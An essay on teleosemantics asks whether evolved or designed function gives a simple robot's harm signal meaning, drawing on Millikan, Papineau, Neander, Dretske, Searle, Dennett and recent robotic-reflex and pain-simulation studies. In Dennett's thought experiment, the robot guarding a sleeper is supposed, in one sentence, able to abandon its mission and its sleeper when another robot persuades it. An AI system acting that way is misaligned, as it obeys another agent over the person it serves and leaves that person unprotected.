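# Teleosemantics and the simple robot: can evolved function give a harm signal its meaning?

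## What teleosemantics claims, and the robot it is tested on

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which a mental state or signal gets its meaning from its biological function. Its function is whatever earlier states or signals of the same kind did that explains why creatures still have them. The name combines *telos*, Greek for purpose, with *semantics*, the study of meaning. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, traces the programme to work by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Its proponents aim to show how a wholly physical thing could represent the world around it, whether or not anybody interprets it.

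The usual test cases for teleosemantics are animals, such as frogs that snap at flies, bees that dance, and monkeys that call. A robot is a useful addition because teleosemantics holds that meaning depends on history, and a robot's makers can know all of its history and wiring.

### The one-sensor robot

The test case is a small, imaginary wheeled robot on a pale floor with dark patches. Nine in ten of the patches lie over heaters hot enough to ruin the robot's wheels and circuits, and the rest are merely dark. The robot has no thermometer, only a sensor that measures the light reflected from the floor. When little light comes back, the sensor switches on an internal state, and while that state is on, the motor runs in reverse.

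The *harm signal* is the internal state that a damage-related sensor switches on and that triggers avoidance. The name doesn't show what the signal is about. An engineer with the circuit diagram could explain every movement of the wheels without saying that the signal is about anything, so the claim that it is about harm, heat, or anything else needs an argument.

The robot also needs an evolutionary history, so its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movement, comes from artificial evolution. A computer generates many controllers at random, runs each one in a robot, scores the results, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. The scoring rule is called the *fitness function*, and here it rewards the distance a robot covers before the trial ends. Robots that linger on hot floor break down and cover little distance. After many generations,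 nearly every controller has the link from low light to reverse gear, because controllers with that link scored better than those without it.

### Aboutness and error

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. This technical term has no special connection with intentions. A state's *content* is what it represents, and this determines whether the state is correct on a given occasion.

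A child can love Santa Claus even though he does not exist. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took such cases to show that intentionality, or aboutness, could not be a physical relation, since a physical relation needs both of the things it relates to exist. The sun, for example, cannot shine on a garden that isn't there. The robot raises the same problem. Its harm signal comes on over dark patches, including the one in ten that has no heater. If the signal is about heat, then over that patch it is about heat that does not exist and so cannot have affected the sensor.

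A signal *misrepresents* when it occurs but what it represents is not the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The person's mental state is directed at the paper, but its content is *cat*. Many philosophers hold that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. If a state has the content *cat*, applying it to a dog must count as a mistake.

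Errors also help explain behaviour. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that people cite correct representations to explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones to explain why it fails. If a man misses his train because he thinks it is earlier than it is, the size of his mistake explains how late he reaches the platform. If the harm signal has content, a false signal should similarly explain why the robot backs away from a harmless patch and loses distance.

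Most of the objections to meaningful robots depend on a further distinction, between *derived* and *original intentionality*. A fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank only because engineers built it for that and drivers read it that way. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is derived from its makers or users, and words plausibly get theirs in the same way. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, sets out the regress that follows if all intentionality is derived. If a sentence has its meaning because speakers connect it with a thought, and the thought has its meaning because a further thought interprets it, the meaning is never explained. Some states must therefore have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's thoughts or intentions.

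Papineau looks for the source of original intentionality in properties that have nothing to do with consciousness. Many philosophers look for it in consciousness, but he thinks this is a mistake, and claims that states with exactly the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing. On this approach, a philosopher can ask whether a robot's states mean anything without first settling whether the robot feels anything.

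### Why correlation is not enough

Fire causes smoke, and people say that smoke means fire. The crude causal theory of content generalizes this into the rule that states of type R represent whatever causes Rs.

Applied to the robot, the rule makes it impossible for the harm signal to be wrong. Dark, hot floor switches the signal on, so the signal represents dark, hot floor. Dark, cool floor also switches it on, so the signal represents that too. If a drop of oil covers the sensor and switches the signal on while the robot is crossing pale, cool floor, oil becomes part of the content as well. Anything that looked like an error becomes part of what the signal means. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a long list of alternatives joined by "or".

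Replacing causation with correlation does not solve the problem. A signal carries correlational information about a condition when the signal's occurrence makes the condition more probable. The harm signal makes heat under the wheels more probable, but also dark paint, a weak current in the light sensor, and a heater drawing power somewhere below. Choosing the strongest correlation does not help because, as Shea points out, a signal usually correlates best with its own immediate causes and effects. In the robot, the strongest correlation would always be with the weak current. And the correlation that matters to an animal may be weak, since even a sign that makes a predator only slightly more probable is worth acting on.

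A natural repair is to count only what causes the signal when the sensor is clean and the circuit is working. But this requires a standard of good condition, which amounts to a view about what the sensor is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's rival theory of content has the same need because it refers to an "intact" perceiver. Teleosemantics tries to supply this standard.

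### Functions that a part can fail to perform

When biologists say that a zebra's stripes function to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Garson points out that this is strange, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects do not bring about their own causes. The explanation works if it refers to earlier generations, whose stripes deterred flies. Those zebras left more young, and today's zebras inherited their stripes from them.

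Larry Wright gave the first developed analysis of this kind. In his 1976 version, the function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The robot's link between signal and motor meets both conditions. It makes the robot leave dark floor, and this generation of controllers has the link because earlier links like it had the same result.

The formula's first clause appears to require that the part actually produce the effect, so a broken part would have no function. Its second clause is too permissive. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip causes current to run through him, and the current keeps his hand clenched. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, so by the formula, conducting electricity is its function. Wright conceded the point and later required that the effect be some kind of benefit.

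Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) identifies natural selection as the process that gives items in organisms their proper functions. On her definition, an item's proper function is whatever earlier items of that type did that both added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, to the spread of their genes through offspring and other relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the item. Since function depends on what earlier items did, a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why there are hearts.

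In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) argues for defining functions by history chiefly because an item can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a faulty can opener may never open a can, yet each has its function. Theories that define functions by an item's present capacities have trouble explaining this. They also count too many effects as functions: clouds produce rain and so keep rivers full, but clouds are not *for* anything. Very roughly, on Millikan's definition, an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did F. She adds a clause for the products of a device that has its own function and normally performs it by making such products.

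"Because" is meant causally here, which separates functions from side effects. Hearts thump as reliably as they pump, but thumping did not help hearts spread. Similarly, if the robot's motor clicks whenever it reverses, the clicking has spread through the population along with the reversing but has not raised any robot's score, so only the reversing is a function. If a solder joint cracks in one robot, so that its signal comes on but the wheels keep rolling forward, the link in that robot still has the function of reversing the motor.

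Neander wrote her definition for physiology, and it mentions organisms and genotypes, which a robot does not have. Applying the idea to a robot requires the wider notion of *selected function*, which is the effect of past items of a type that explains why items of that type were kept or copied. Others had already broadened the idea. Millikan allows functions that arise from cultural copying, Papineau appeals to learning, and Garson suggests that a process which only keeps some neural connections and discards others can count as selection. Philosophers disagree about how far to broaden it and about how far back in a trait's history to look. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection once favoured for flight, and since nobody thinks flippers are for flying, some theorists count only recent selection.

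"The motor should have reversed" is a statement of fact that compares one robot with the performances that explain its design. None of this implies that anything *ought* to happen in a moral sense.

### Four accounts of what the signal means

The robot's axle has a function but represents nothing, so having a function isn't enough for having content. Teleosemantic theories therefore focus on systems with a *producer*, which makes a signal, and a *consumer*, which acts on it. In the robot, the producer is the light sensor with its switching circuit, and the consumer is the circuit that reverses the motor. The theories differ mainly on whether the producer or the consumer determines the signal's content.

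Millikan starts from the consumer of the signal, which in the robot is the reversing circuit. She would first ask what reversing circuits did in the past that led to more of them. They took robots off floor that would have wrecked them. She would then set aside every occasion on which reversing did no good, however common, and ask what had to be true of the world on the remaining occasions for reversing to help when the signal was on. The floor had to be hot. The content of the harm signal is therefore *hot floor here*, and the signal is false over a cool dark patch even though every component is working perfectly.

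The same procedure gives the content of a honeybee's dance, which Shea uses to explain the theory. Two seconds of waggling straight up might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights fed the hive in the past when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Gravity was just as necessary to those flights, but Millikan excludes it from the content because it never varies. Only conditions that change with the signal, according to some rule, can be part of what the signal represents. Her theory also doesn't require the signal to be very reliable. The robots' signal and the heat need only have occurred together often enough for the robots to benefit.

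Papineau's account is close to hers. On his account, if a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and has the biological purpose of achieving some end E, then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the robot, R is the harm signal, B is reversing, E is keeping the machinery undamaged, and C is again hot floor. E need not be survival or copying in general. Papineau borrows from Neander the idea that a part's own function is the most immediate effect it has the job of producing. The heart's own function is pumping rather than circulating oxygen, because a fault in the lungs can stop oxygen from circulating. Likewise, the reversing circuit has done its job once the robot is off the heat, even if the battery then dies.

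He uses the schema to answer a complaint about false alarms. Vervet monkeys give one call for leopards, another for eagles and a third for snakes. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Natural selection might well produce monkeys that often give false alarms, because missing an eagle can be fatal and looking up needlessly does little harm. The call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. So the meaning of the robot's signal doesn't depend on nine in ten dark patches in its arena being hot. If only one in ten were hot, the signal would still mean heat, as long as heat did enough damage to make reversing beneficial overall.

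Lucky successes do not determine what the signal means either. If a robot backs away from a cool patch and so escapes a lamp falling from the ceiling, it has survived because of a signal that is still false, because the lamp does not help explain why controllers have the link.

In Papineau's full theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the desire behind the action. The one-sensor robot has nothing much like a desire, so only the plain schema applies.

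Neander looks instead to the device that produces the signal, and reaches a different answer. Selection can favour a device only for dispositions it has. The floor sensor has no disposition to respond to heat, since the signal stays off over a warm pale patch and comes on over a cool dark one. Selection therefore cannot have favoured the sensor for responding to heat, but favoured it for responding to dark floor, so the harm signal represents *dark floor*. The response was useful because dark floor was usually hot, but that is a fact about the robot's evolution, not part of the signal's content. The signal is true over a cool dark patch, even though the robot loses distance there. The signal can still be false, as when oil on the sensor sets it off over pale floor.

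The dim light that reaches the sensor is a nearer cause of the signal than the dark floor is, so we need a reason why the signal means dark floor and not dim light. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to dim light because it was a means of responding to dark floor, and not the other way round.

The fourth theorist, Fred Dretske, started from information. In his strict sense, a state *indicates* a condition only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Because a state cannot indicate a condition that doesn't hold, Dretske added function to account for error. On his view, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and it acquires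 that function when some process recruits it, because of what it indicates, to cause a movement.

Taken literally, this standard means that the robot's signal never indicated heat. Only nine in ten dark patches were hot, so the probability of heat given the signal was 0.9 throughout the robot's evolution. Nothing can therefore have recruited the signal for indicating heat. It did indicate dark floor, provided that the sensor was clean, and it would have indicated heat too if every dark patch had been hot. Fodor doubted that natural conditions often meet so strict a standard, and Dretske at times wrote as if a looser one would do.

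Dretske found a further difficulty in certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that steer them down, along the earth's magnetic field, into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes them swim up to their deaths. This looks like a natural mistake, but it isn't one if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 he concluded that determinate content requires a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. The one-sensor robot fails this test because it has a single fixed way of detecting anything. By 1988 he no longer required learning for content in general, only for content that explains behaviour.

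So the theorists disagree about a machine with one sensor and one response, and they disagree in the same way about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a passing speck.

### Three questions about the harm signal

To ask whether the robot's signal "really means" anything is to run several questions together. It helps to keep them apart:

- Does the signal represent at all, or is it merely a link in a chain of causes?
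- If it represents, what is its content?
- Is that content original, or does it depend on the thoughts of makers or users?

Whether something represents at all, what it represents, and whether its content is derived are questions whose answers can vary independently. A fuel gauge represents something definite, but its content is derived. People can agree about what the magnets in the bacteria do for them and still doubt that a magnet represents anything. Shea declines to separate representing at all from representing something in particular, because he holds that a theory of content has to explain both. This may be wise for an account of brains. The separation is useful with robots, because critics who agree that there is no meaning in the machine often have different reasons. One may think the signal is too simple to represent anything, while another may allow that it represents heat but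 insist that its meaning comes from the programmer.

If functions are to explain where original aboutness comes from, they cannot themselves depend on someone's aims or beliefs, or the account is circular. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because designers wanted it to, so any content resting on that function would be borrowed, like the fuel gauge's. Satisfying Wright's formula is therefore not enough, since he meant it to cover artefacts as well as organs. The selection must also be non-intentional. It need not be natural selection over evolutionary time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several theorists look to learning or conditioning. Some history is still required, and Millikan accepts that an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have no proper functions.

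Whether the one-sensor robot meets the condition depends on how its signal came to be linked to its motor. If an engineer had soldered the link because she believed that dark floor was hot, her belief would be part of the explanation. Nobody chose the link in the evolved robot, but somebody chose the fitness function, built the arena, and set the computer to copy the winners. How much this matters may depend on the scoring rule. A rule that awarded points for every second spent off dark floor would write the experimenter's idea of what to avoid directly into the scores. A rule that rewards distance mentions neither darkness nor heat, and leaves the heaters to eliminate robots from the competition. The choice of rule affects the signal's content as well as its originality. Under the dark-floor rule, reversing would raise the score on cool dark patches too, so Millikan's procedure would give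 the signal the content *dark floor*.

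## A robot designed to back away from harm

Today's robots mostly get their protective reflexes from engineers, not evolution. An engineer decides what the robot should avoid, chooses a sensor, and connects it to the motors. A harm signal built this way seems to have meaning only because its designers gave it one, and many philosophers think the same is true of every state of every machine.

### A finger that retracts from a pin

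In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robotic finger that pulls back when a pin presses into it. The fingertip is a soft membrane with a reflective coating. Red, green and blue lights shine on the coating while a camera takes up to 400 pictures a second. A dent tilts the surface, which changes the proportions of the three colours it reflects, so the colour at each point shows how steeply the membrane slopes there.

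A chip connected to the camera turns these slopes into depths. It solves the equation ∇²z = ∇·g, where g is the measured slopes and z is the depth at each point, to find the surface whose slopes best match the measurements across the whole fingertip. Small measuring errors would accumulate if the chip instead calculated depth by adding up the slopes along a single path. The calculation takes the same number of steps for every picture, so the first depth is always ready 0.211 milliseconds after the first pixel arrives.

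The experimenters store a threshold depth in the chip, and a comparator checks every depth against it. When a depth exceeds the threshold, the comparator switches on an output line, which triggers the motor command without an outside computer. Four motors then retract the finger. The "on" state of that output line is the finger's harm signal.

In 50 filmed trials, the finger started to move an average of 28.3 milliseconds after contact, and the motors accounted for 18.1 of those milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues also tested a more conventional arrangement, in which a commercial touch sensor sends images to a PC that controls the same motors, and it took 169.9 milliseconds. The two arrangements used different sensors, so the chip may not account for all of the sixfold difference. The finger was faster than people, who take 65 to 137 milliseconds to pull away from a painful stimulus. These figures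 measure only speed, and the team did not report whether retracting spared the membrane any damage.

Tests on a humanoid robot give better evidence that a fast reflex softens a blow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexArc*, covered parts of the robot with pressure-sensitive fabric and gave it a reflex that reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of a collision. They had the robot swing its arm down onto a box, with and without an extra 20-millisecond delay, which imitated the wait if the signal first had to pass through the program that controls the robot's whole body. Without the delay, the first peak of force was 14.25 newtons instead of 21.64, and the total push on the box was less than half as large.

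### The case for borrowed meaning

It is natural to say that the finger's signal means "damage is about to happen". The objection accepts this description and asks what makes it true:

1. The signal could be about several things, such as a depth above the stored number, a pin, or damage about to happen.
2. Nothing in the finger's wiring or behaviour singles out one of these as what the signal represents.
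3. So if the signal means that damage is about to happen, this is because the engineers built it to warn of damage.
4. Content that depends on someone else's thoughts or intentions is derived.
5. The signal's content is therefore derived.

Zhu and colleagues come close to stating the third premise. They say they pressed a pin into the sensor "using contact depth to represent increasing deformation of skin". Depth represents a threat to skin because the experimenters decided it would. If they put the same comparator, with the same threshold, behind a push-button, its signal would mean that somebody had pressed the button.

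A robot arm in Prague shows that hardware does little to settle whether a signal means harm. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes an industrial arm covered with ten air-filled pads. When the pressure in a pad rises by 6 hectopascals or more, the arm withdraws. The team chose this threshold by trying values on their own robot. Fifteen volunteers then played a game in which they used one finger to touch whichever pad had turned red and watched the arm pull away.

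One finger is unlikely to damage an industrial arm. If the signal is a damage warning, it was therefore false nearly every time a volunteer touched the arm, but if it is a cue to react to touch, it was true every time. The pads, pressures and program are the same under both interpretations. The researchers had both purposes, since they wanted a protective reflex and also wanted to learn which kind of withdrawal people find natural.

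The humanoid's main controller, which had learned to make the body follow set movements, tended to treat a protective withdrawal as a mistake and push the limb back. Without Wang and colleagues' remedy, the limb stayed an average of 6.7 centimetres from the point of contact, compared with 11.1 with it. The controller's correction counts as interference because the engineers wanted the limb out of harm's way. Physics alone doesn't make either the withdrawal or the correction an error.

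Even what counts as "damage" seems to depend on what the engineers want. A puncture in the fingertip is damage because people want to keep using the sensor. If they had designed the material to tear open on contact, the same hole would mean it was working as intended.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) advertises an electronic skin with "active pain detection". The Prague team calls the number that sets how strongly the arm reacts the "pain gain", but makes clear that the arm only detects potentially damaging contact and that the topic is not subjective pain. Such labels reflect what the makers intended, and by themselves they give no reason to think that the machine has mental states.

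### Searle on thirst

The American philosopher John Searle drew the distinctions on which this objection usually relies. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three remarks about thirst. Someone who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. His thirst has *intrinsic* intentionality because it includes a desire to drink, which he has whatever anyone else thinks about him. Another person explains that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The sentence really has this meaning, but its intentionality is *derived* from the people who use French. A third person says that his lawn is thirsty. He is describing the lawn *as if* it wanted water, but everyone knows it doesn't. Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality.

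Searle calls intentionality "intrinsic" when it does not depend on an observer, which is close to the meaning of "original". But "intrinsic" can also suggest that a state's meaning lies wholly within the state, which teleosemanticists deny.

A visitor who sees the finger retract and says it doesn't like pins is speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a lawn thirsty. An engineer who reads the output line as a damage warning is treating it more like the French sentence, which gets its meaning from the people who use it. The objection therefore doesn't imply that the signal is meaningless, because derived meaning is real meaning. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, even though its standard of correctness came from outside the gauge.

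In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle allows that a manufactured thing could have a mind if it reproduced the powers by which brains cause minds. He thinks people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend human purposes. On his view, the finger has no mind because it is only such a tool and has nothing like a brain's power to produce intrinsic intentionality, which he ties to consciousness.

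### The vending machine in Panama

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). He accepts what the objection claims about simple machines, then argues that the same is true of people.

Daniel Dennett's simple machine is the coin-tester in an American soft-drink dispenser, which he calls a two-bitser because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a state he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into state Q. The physics is equally regular in both cases, so it cannot show that the quarter is right and the disc is wrong. The device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-discs, because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

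Now someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The tester accepts them, as it should in Panama, where an American quarter now counts as the worthless disc. The state that meant "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

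Dennett agrees with Millikan that when the meaning changed depends on selection. If the holder of the local drinks franchise picked the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detected the first one that anybody put in. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance meant nothing, although people there might soon notice how useful it was and put it to work. Dennett also imagines a counter inside the device that still shows the total from its ten years in America, but it is hard to see why that number should make any difference.

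Believers in original intentionality can agree with all this, since they think a vending machine has no meaning of its own. Dennett reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant for this reason. The dispute begins when Dennett treats a person in the same way. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose somebody takes him to a planet with no horses, only "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell apart from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Fodor and Searle think there must be a fact about what Jones really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that once we know how Jones's state arose and what it does for him, there may be nothing further to discover.

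### The robot that guards a sleeper

So far the reply depends on defenders of original intentionality giving up an intuition, and they can refuse. Dennett intends his second story to make refusing harder.

A client wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by lying unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than four hundred years, and the client cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. The client therefore builds a giant robot around the capsule, one that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

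Because the client will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with sleepers inside, all competing for the same fuel, so it needs to judge when to cooperate with them. Dennett supposes that it also monitors its own internal states and can report on them. It forms goals that the client never thought of, and some of them take a century to pursue. It might sacrifice its mission and the sleeper if another robot persuades it to.

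The objection is that the robot doesn't really plan or recognize anything, because all its apparent thoughts get their meaning from the client's wish to survive. But in 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. Human beings exist because bodies like theirs carried genes into later generations. People can have aims that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot can have aims that do nothing for the client. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to preserve something else, human intentionality is derived for the same reason.

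He admits that genes are a poor source of meaning, because they are stupid and benefit from the design without doing any of the designing. Natural selection does the designing, so borrowed meaning traces back to it and no further. He says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

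Dennett suspects that his opponents resist this because of its implications. If people are artefacts of natural selection, they have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, any more than the coin-tester does. If the evidence equally supports two accounts of what some part of the mind is for, no hidden fact makes one of them correct.

### What natural selection has to lend

The comparison between the client and natural selection relies on two senses of "derived". A fuel gauge derives its meaning from people who already have thoughts about petrol. A valley derives its shape from a glacier only in the sense that the glacier caused it. By Dennett's own account, natural selection involves no representation. So although it can cause human intentionality, it cannot supply the content of human thoughts in the way that people supply the gauge's meaning.

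Defenders of original intentionality regard this difference as decisive. They hold that human thoughts can have original intentionality even if Dawkins is right about where humans came from, but that the finger's signal cannot, because engineers designed it with damage in mind. Dretske drew a similar line. He distinguished the functions that people assign to things from natural functions, which do not depend on anyone's purposes, and called meaning based on assigned functions "tainted".

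Dennett himself points out that his robot had a conscious engineer with foresight and living things did not. He answers that a blind process is the right place for the regress of borrowed meaning to end. This is a good answer to the regress. But if a process without thoughts can produce states that are about things, then those states are the first in the chain to have any content, and calling them derived does not make them depend on anyone else's mind. The argument therefore fails to show that human meaning is borrowed in the way a robot's is. Its positive claim that meaning can begin with selection survives, and teleosemantics needs that claim.

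Dennett's point about indeterminacy holds up better. Original content that rests on function can be no more definite than the function is, and natural selection has no intentions that could settle what the function is. He doubts that consulting a designer's intentions would help either. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a hopeless watch that is a superb paperweight. The maker's intention is clear, but Dennett thinks it need not settle what the object is.

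Searle would reject the argument at an earlier step. He credits Darwin with removing purpose from nature, and in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) he argues that functions are always relative to an observer. Hearts pump blood, and their pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived. But according to Searle, when we say that hearts are *for* pumping, we also assume that survival is worth having, and this value comes from us. If he is right, evolution cannot give a robot's signal original meaning either, because selected functions would depend on us as much as the function of a fuel gauge does.

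A teleosemanticist can reply that the definition of a selected function mentions only history, not value, and that the history would be the same if nobody had ever cared whether animals survived. The reply is right about the history, but Searle's real disagreement with teleosemanticists is about whether that history also sets a standard, so that a signal that fails to do what its ancestors did is *mistaken* and not just different.

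Dretske took a middle position on the sleeper's robot, writing to Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it was first made. The functions its engineers planned would only be assigned, but by learning from its surroundings it could develop states whose functions nobody had assigned. Dennett repeats an objection from Fodor, who asked when the learning period ends, since on Dretske's theory a creature can misrepresent only after that. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state its function within one lifetime, selection over many generations should be able to do the same for an innate state.

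The retracting finger learns nothing, so Dretske would class its signal's function as assigned. The humanoid's case is less simple, because its main controller learned by practising in 4,096 simulated environments at once. But Wang and colleagues wrote the scoring rule for that practice, which included a reward for moving the struck part of the body away from the contact. They left some of the movements to learning but decided in advance that retreating would count as success.

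### Functions that come from a maker's purpose

Millikan agrees that the finger owes its function to its makers, but she thinks it literally has that function. Her definition of proper functions has a clause for the products of other devices, which she illustrates with a chameleon in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the animal's colour to whatever it sits on. If it sits on something that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin may take on a pattern that has never existed before. Selection cannot have favoured earlier copies of that pattern, but the pattern still has the function of matching the new surface, because the mechanism does its job by producing such patterns. Millikan calls this a *derived proper function*.

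Human intentions fit the same scheme. An intention has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment. The engineers intended to make a finger that would retract before a pin could harm it, and this intention led them to install the comparator. The comparator therefore had the function of triggering retraction even before the first trial. The human capacity to form intentions got its own functions from natural selection, which involves no thought, so the explanation doesn't end with the engineers' intentions.

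In Millikan's procedure for finding content, the consumer of the finger's signal is the motor circuit, whose job is to get the fingertip away before something harms it. Retracting does this job only when something is about to harm the fingertip, so the signal represents imminent harm to the fingertip. If a smooth, harmless knob dents the membrane past the threshold, the signal is false, although the chip has measured the dent's depth correctly.

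Something can have a derived function without having derived intentionality. The chameleon's pattern gets its function from a skin mechanism, without anyone's thoughts being involved. The finger, however, gets its function from an intention, which already has content, so the signal's content is derived. On Millikan's theory, the objection is therefore correct about this robot. She would add that the past fixes this content, so it does not change when a visitor mistakes the finger for a toy, and it would remain even if the engineers forgot they had built the finger.

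Mass production could complicate the verdict. A manufacturer might sell several designs of finger and keep making whichever is returned least often for repair, without anyone at the company knowing what the comparator does. Fingers with comparators would be punctured less often, so the company would make more of them. The comparator would still have the function its inventors gave it, but it would also have a selected function, because the punctures it prevented would help explain why later fingers have comparators.

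### What an evolved finger would add

An evolved finger would have the selected function even without the inventors. Suppose a thousand fingers evolve as the one-sensor robot did, starting with random thresholds and signals that make some fingers retract, some push forward and some stay still. They sort small parts on a bench littered with pins. The fitness function rewards the number of parts sorted, and a finger with a punctured membrane soon stops sorting.

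After enough generations, most of the fingers would probably retract at a depth slightly short of what the membrane can stand. An engineer could read that number off the chip and be surprised by it. To explain it, she would have to cite the punctures that earlier fingers had escaped, not anyone's belief about pins. Damage would also matter beyond the users' convenience, because it would have affected which settings the computer copied. In the Shanghai laboratory, by contrast, a puncture could change the design only if an engineer noticed it and decided to act on it.

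Someone would still have chosen to reward sorting, just as someone chose to reward distance for the one-sensor robot. But whoever chose sorting would not need to have thought about pins, depths or retreat.

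## Simulated organisms that evolved a pain signal

*The Evolution of Pain* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2007) describes two populations of simulated organisms that had to find food and also keep still while injured. In the first population, the experimenters supplied a pain signal and the response to it evolved. In the second, the signal's reliability evolved as well.

The simulation was designed to study how sensing the inside of the body differs from sensing the outside world. Light reflects off food whether or not any animal can see it, so evolution only has to produce an animal that uses the light. An injured joint doesn't automatically send a signal to the brain, so evolution has to produce both the signal and the response to it. Clinical evidence suggests why such a signal would evolve. People who cannot feel pain tend to die young, in some cases because they don't shift position often enough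 to protect their joints.

### Stopping when the pain unit is on

Each of the 100 organisms in the first simulation lives in its own copy of a square world with five pieces of food. It lives for 500 time steps, divided into ten epochs of 50, and starts each epoch at a random place, facing in a random direction. Injuries occur at random and heal on their own after 20 steps.

A small neural network controls the organism. Two input units register the distance and direction of the nearest food. They connect to two middle units, which connect to two output units, one for turning and one for moving forward. A third input, the pain unit, is 1 while the organism is injured and 0 otherwise, and it connects directly to both outputs. Only the strengths of the connections, called weights, can evolve. The weights start as random numbers between −5 and +5. A negative weight makes activity in one unit suppress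 activity in the next.

An organism gains one point for each piece of food it reaches, and a new piece then appears elsewhere. It loses two points for each step it takes forward while the pain unit is 1. The 20 highest scorers each have five offspring, which inherit their parent's weights with a 1% chance of mutation per weight. Acerbi and Parisi ran the simulation for 1,000 generations, repeated it ten times and averaged the results.

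The evolved organisms stopped on 90% of the steps when the pain unit was on but on only 15% of all steps, so they were not just sluggish. Within a few generations, the connection from the pain unit to the movement output became strongly negative, so the pain unit suppressed movement when it came on. The connection from the pain unit to the turning output stayed near zero because turning on the spot carried no penalty.

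So only the connection to the movement output has a selected function. Organisms moved anyway on one in ten pain steps. On those steps the signal was accurate but the response failed, which is a different fault from a false signal.

### Whether the injuries mattered

In this simulation, only the consumer evolved. The experimenters wrote the producer, the part of the program that switches the pain unit on during an injury, so its function is assigned, like that of the comparator in the retracting finger. This is compatible with a theory that starts from the consumer. In Papineau's schema, R is the active pain unit, B is stopping, and E is avoiding the loss of two points. The problem is C, the condition under which stopping avoids the loss.

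C is just that the pain unit is on, although one would expect it to be injury. The scoring rule takes away two points for moving while the unit is 1, and injury is not part of the rule. If a fault switched the unit on in a healthy organism, moving would still lose two points, so the organism would still score higher by stopping. If the unit stayed off during an injury, the organism could go on eating without any penalty. The signal therefore represents its own occurrence. Such a signal can never be false, and many philosophers would conclude that it represents nothing.

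The injuries have no other role in the program. Acerbi and Parisi say that rest speeds up healing, but an injury lasts 20 steps whatever the organism does, and they mention no effect on its speed or ability to eat. If they had removed the injuries and switched the pain unit on at random for 20 steps at a time, the same networks would have evolved.

Dretske's theory faces the same difficulty. The pain unit meets his strict standard for indicating injury, since the program never switches it on without an injury. But he also requires that some process recruit the signal *because of* what it indicates, and the process here would have recruited it in the same way even if it had indicated nothing.

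A defender might answer that in every actual case an injury switched on the unit, so injuries are part of the causal history of each lost point. That is true, but the random-number generator that started the injury is also part of that history, and nobody thinks the signal is about the generator. In this program, injury can affect the score only through the signal, whereas an animal's broken leg goes on doing harm even if the nerve fails.

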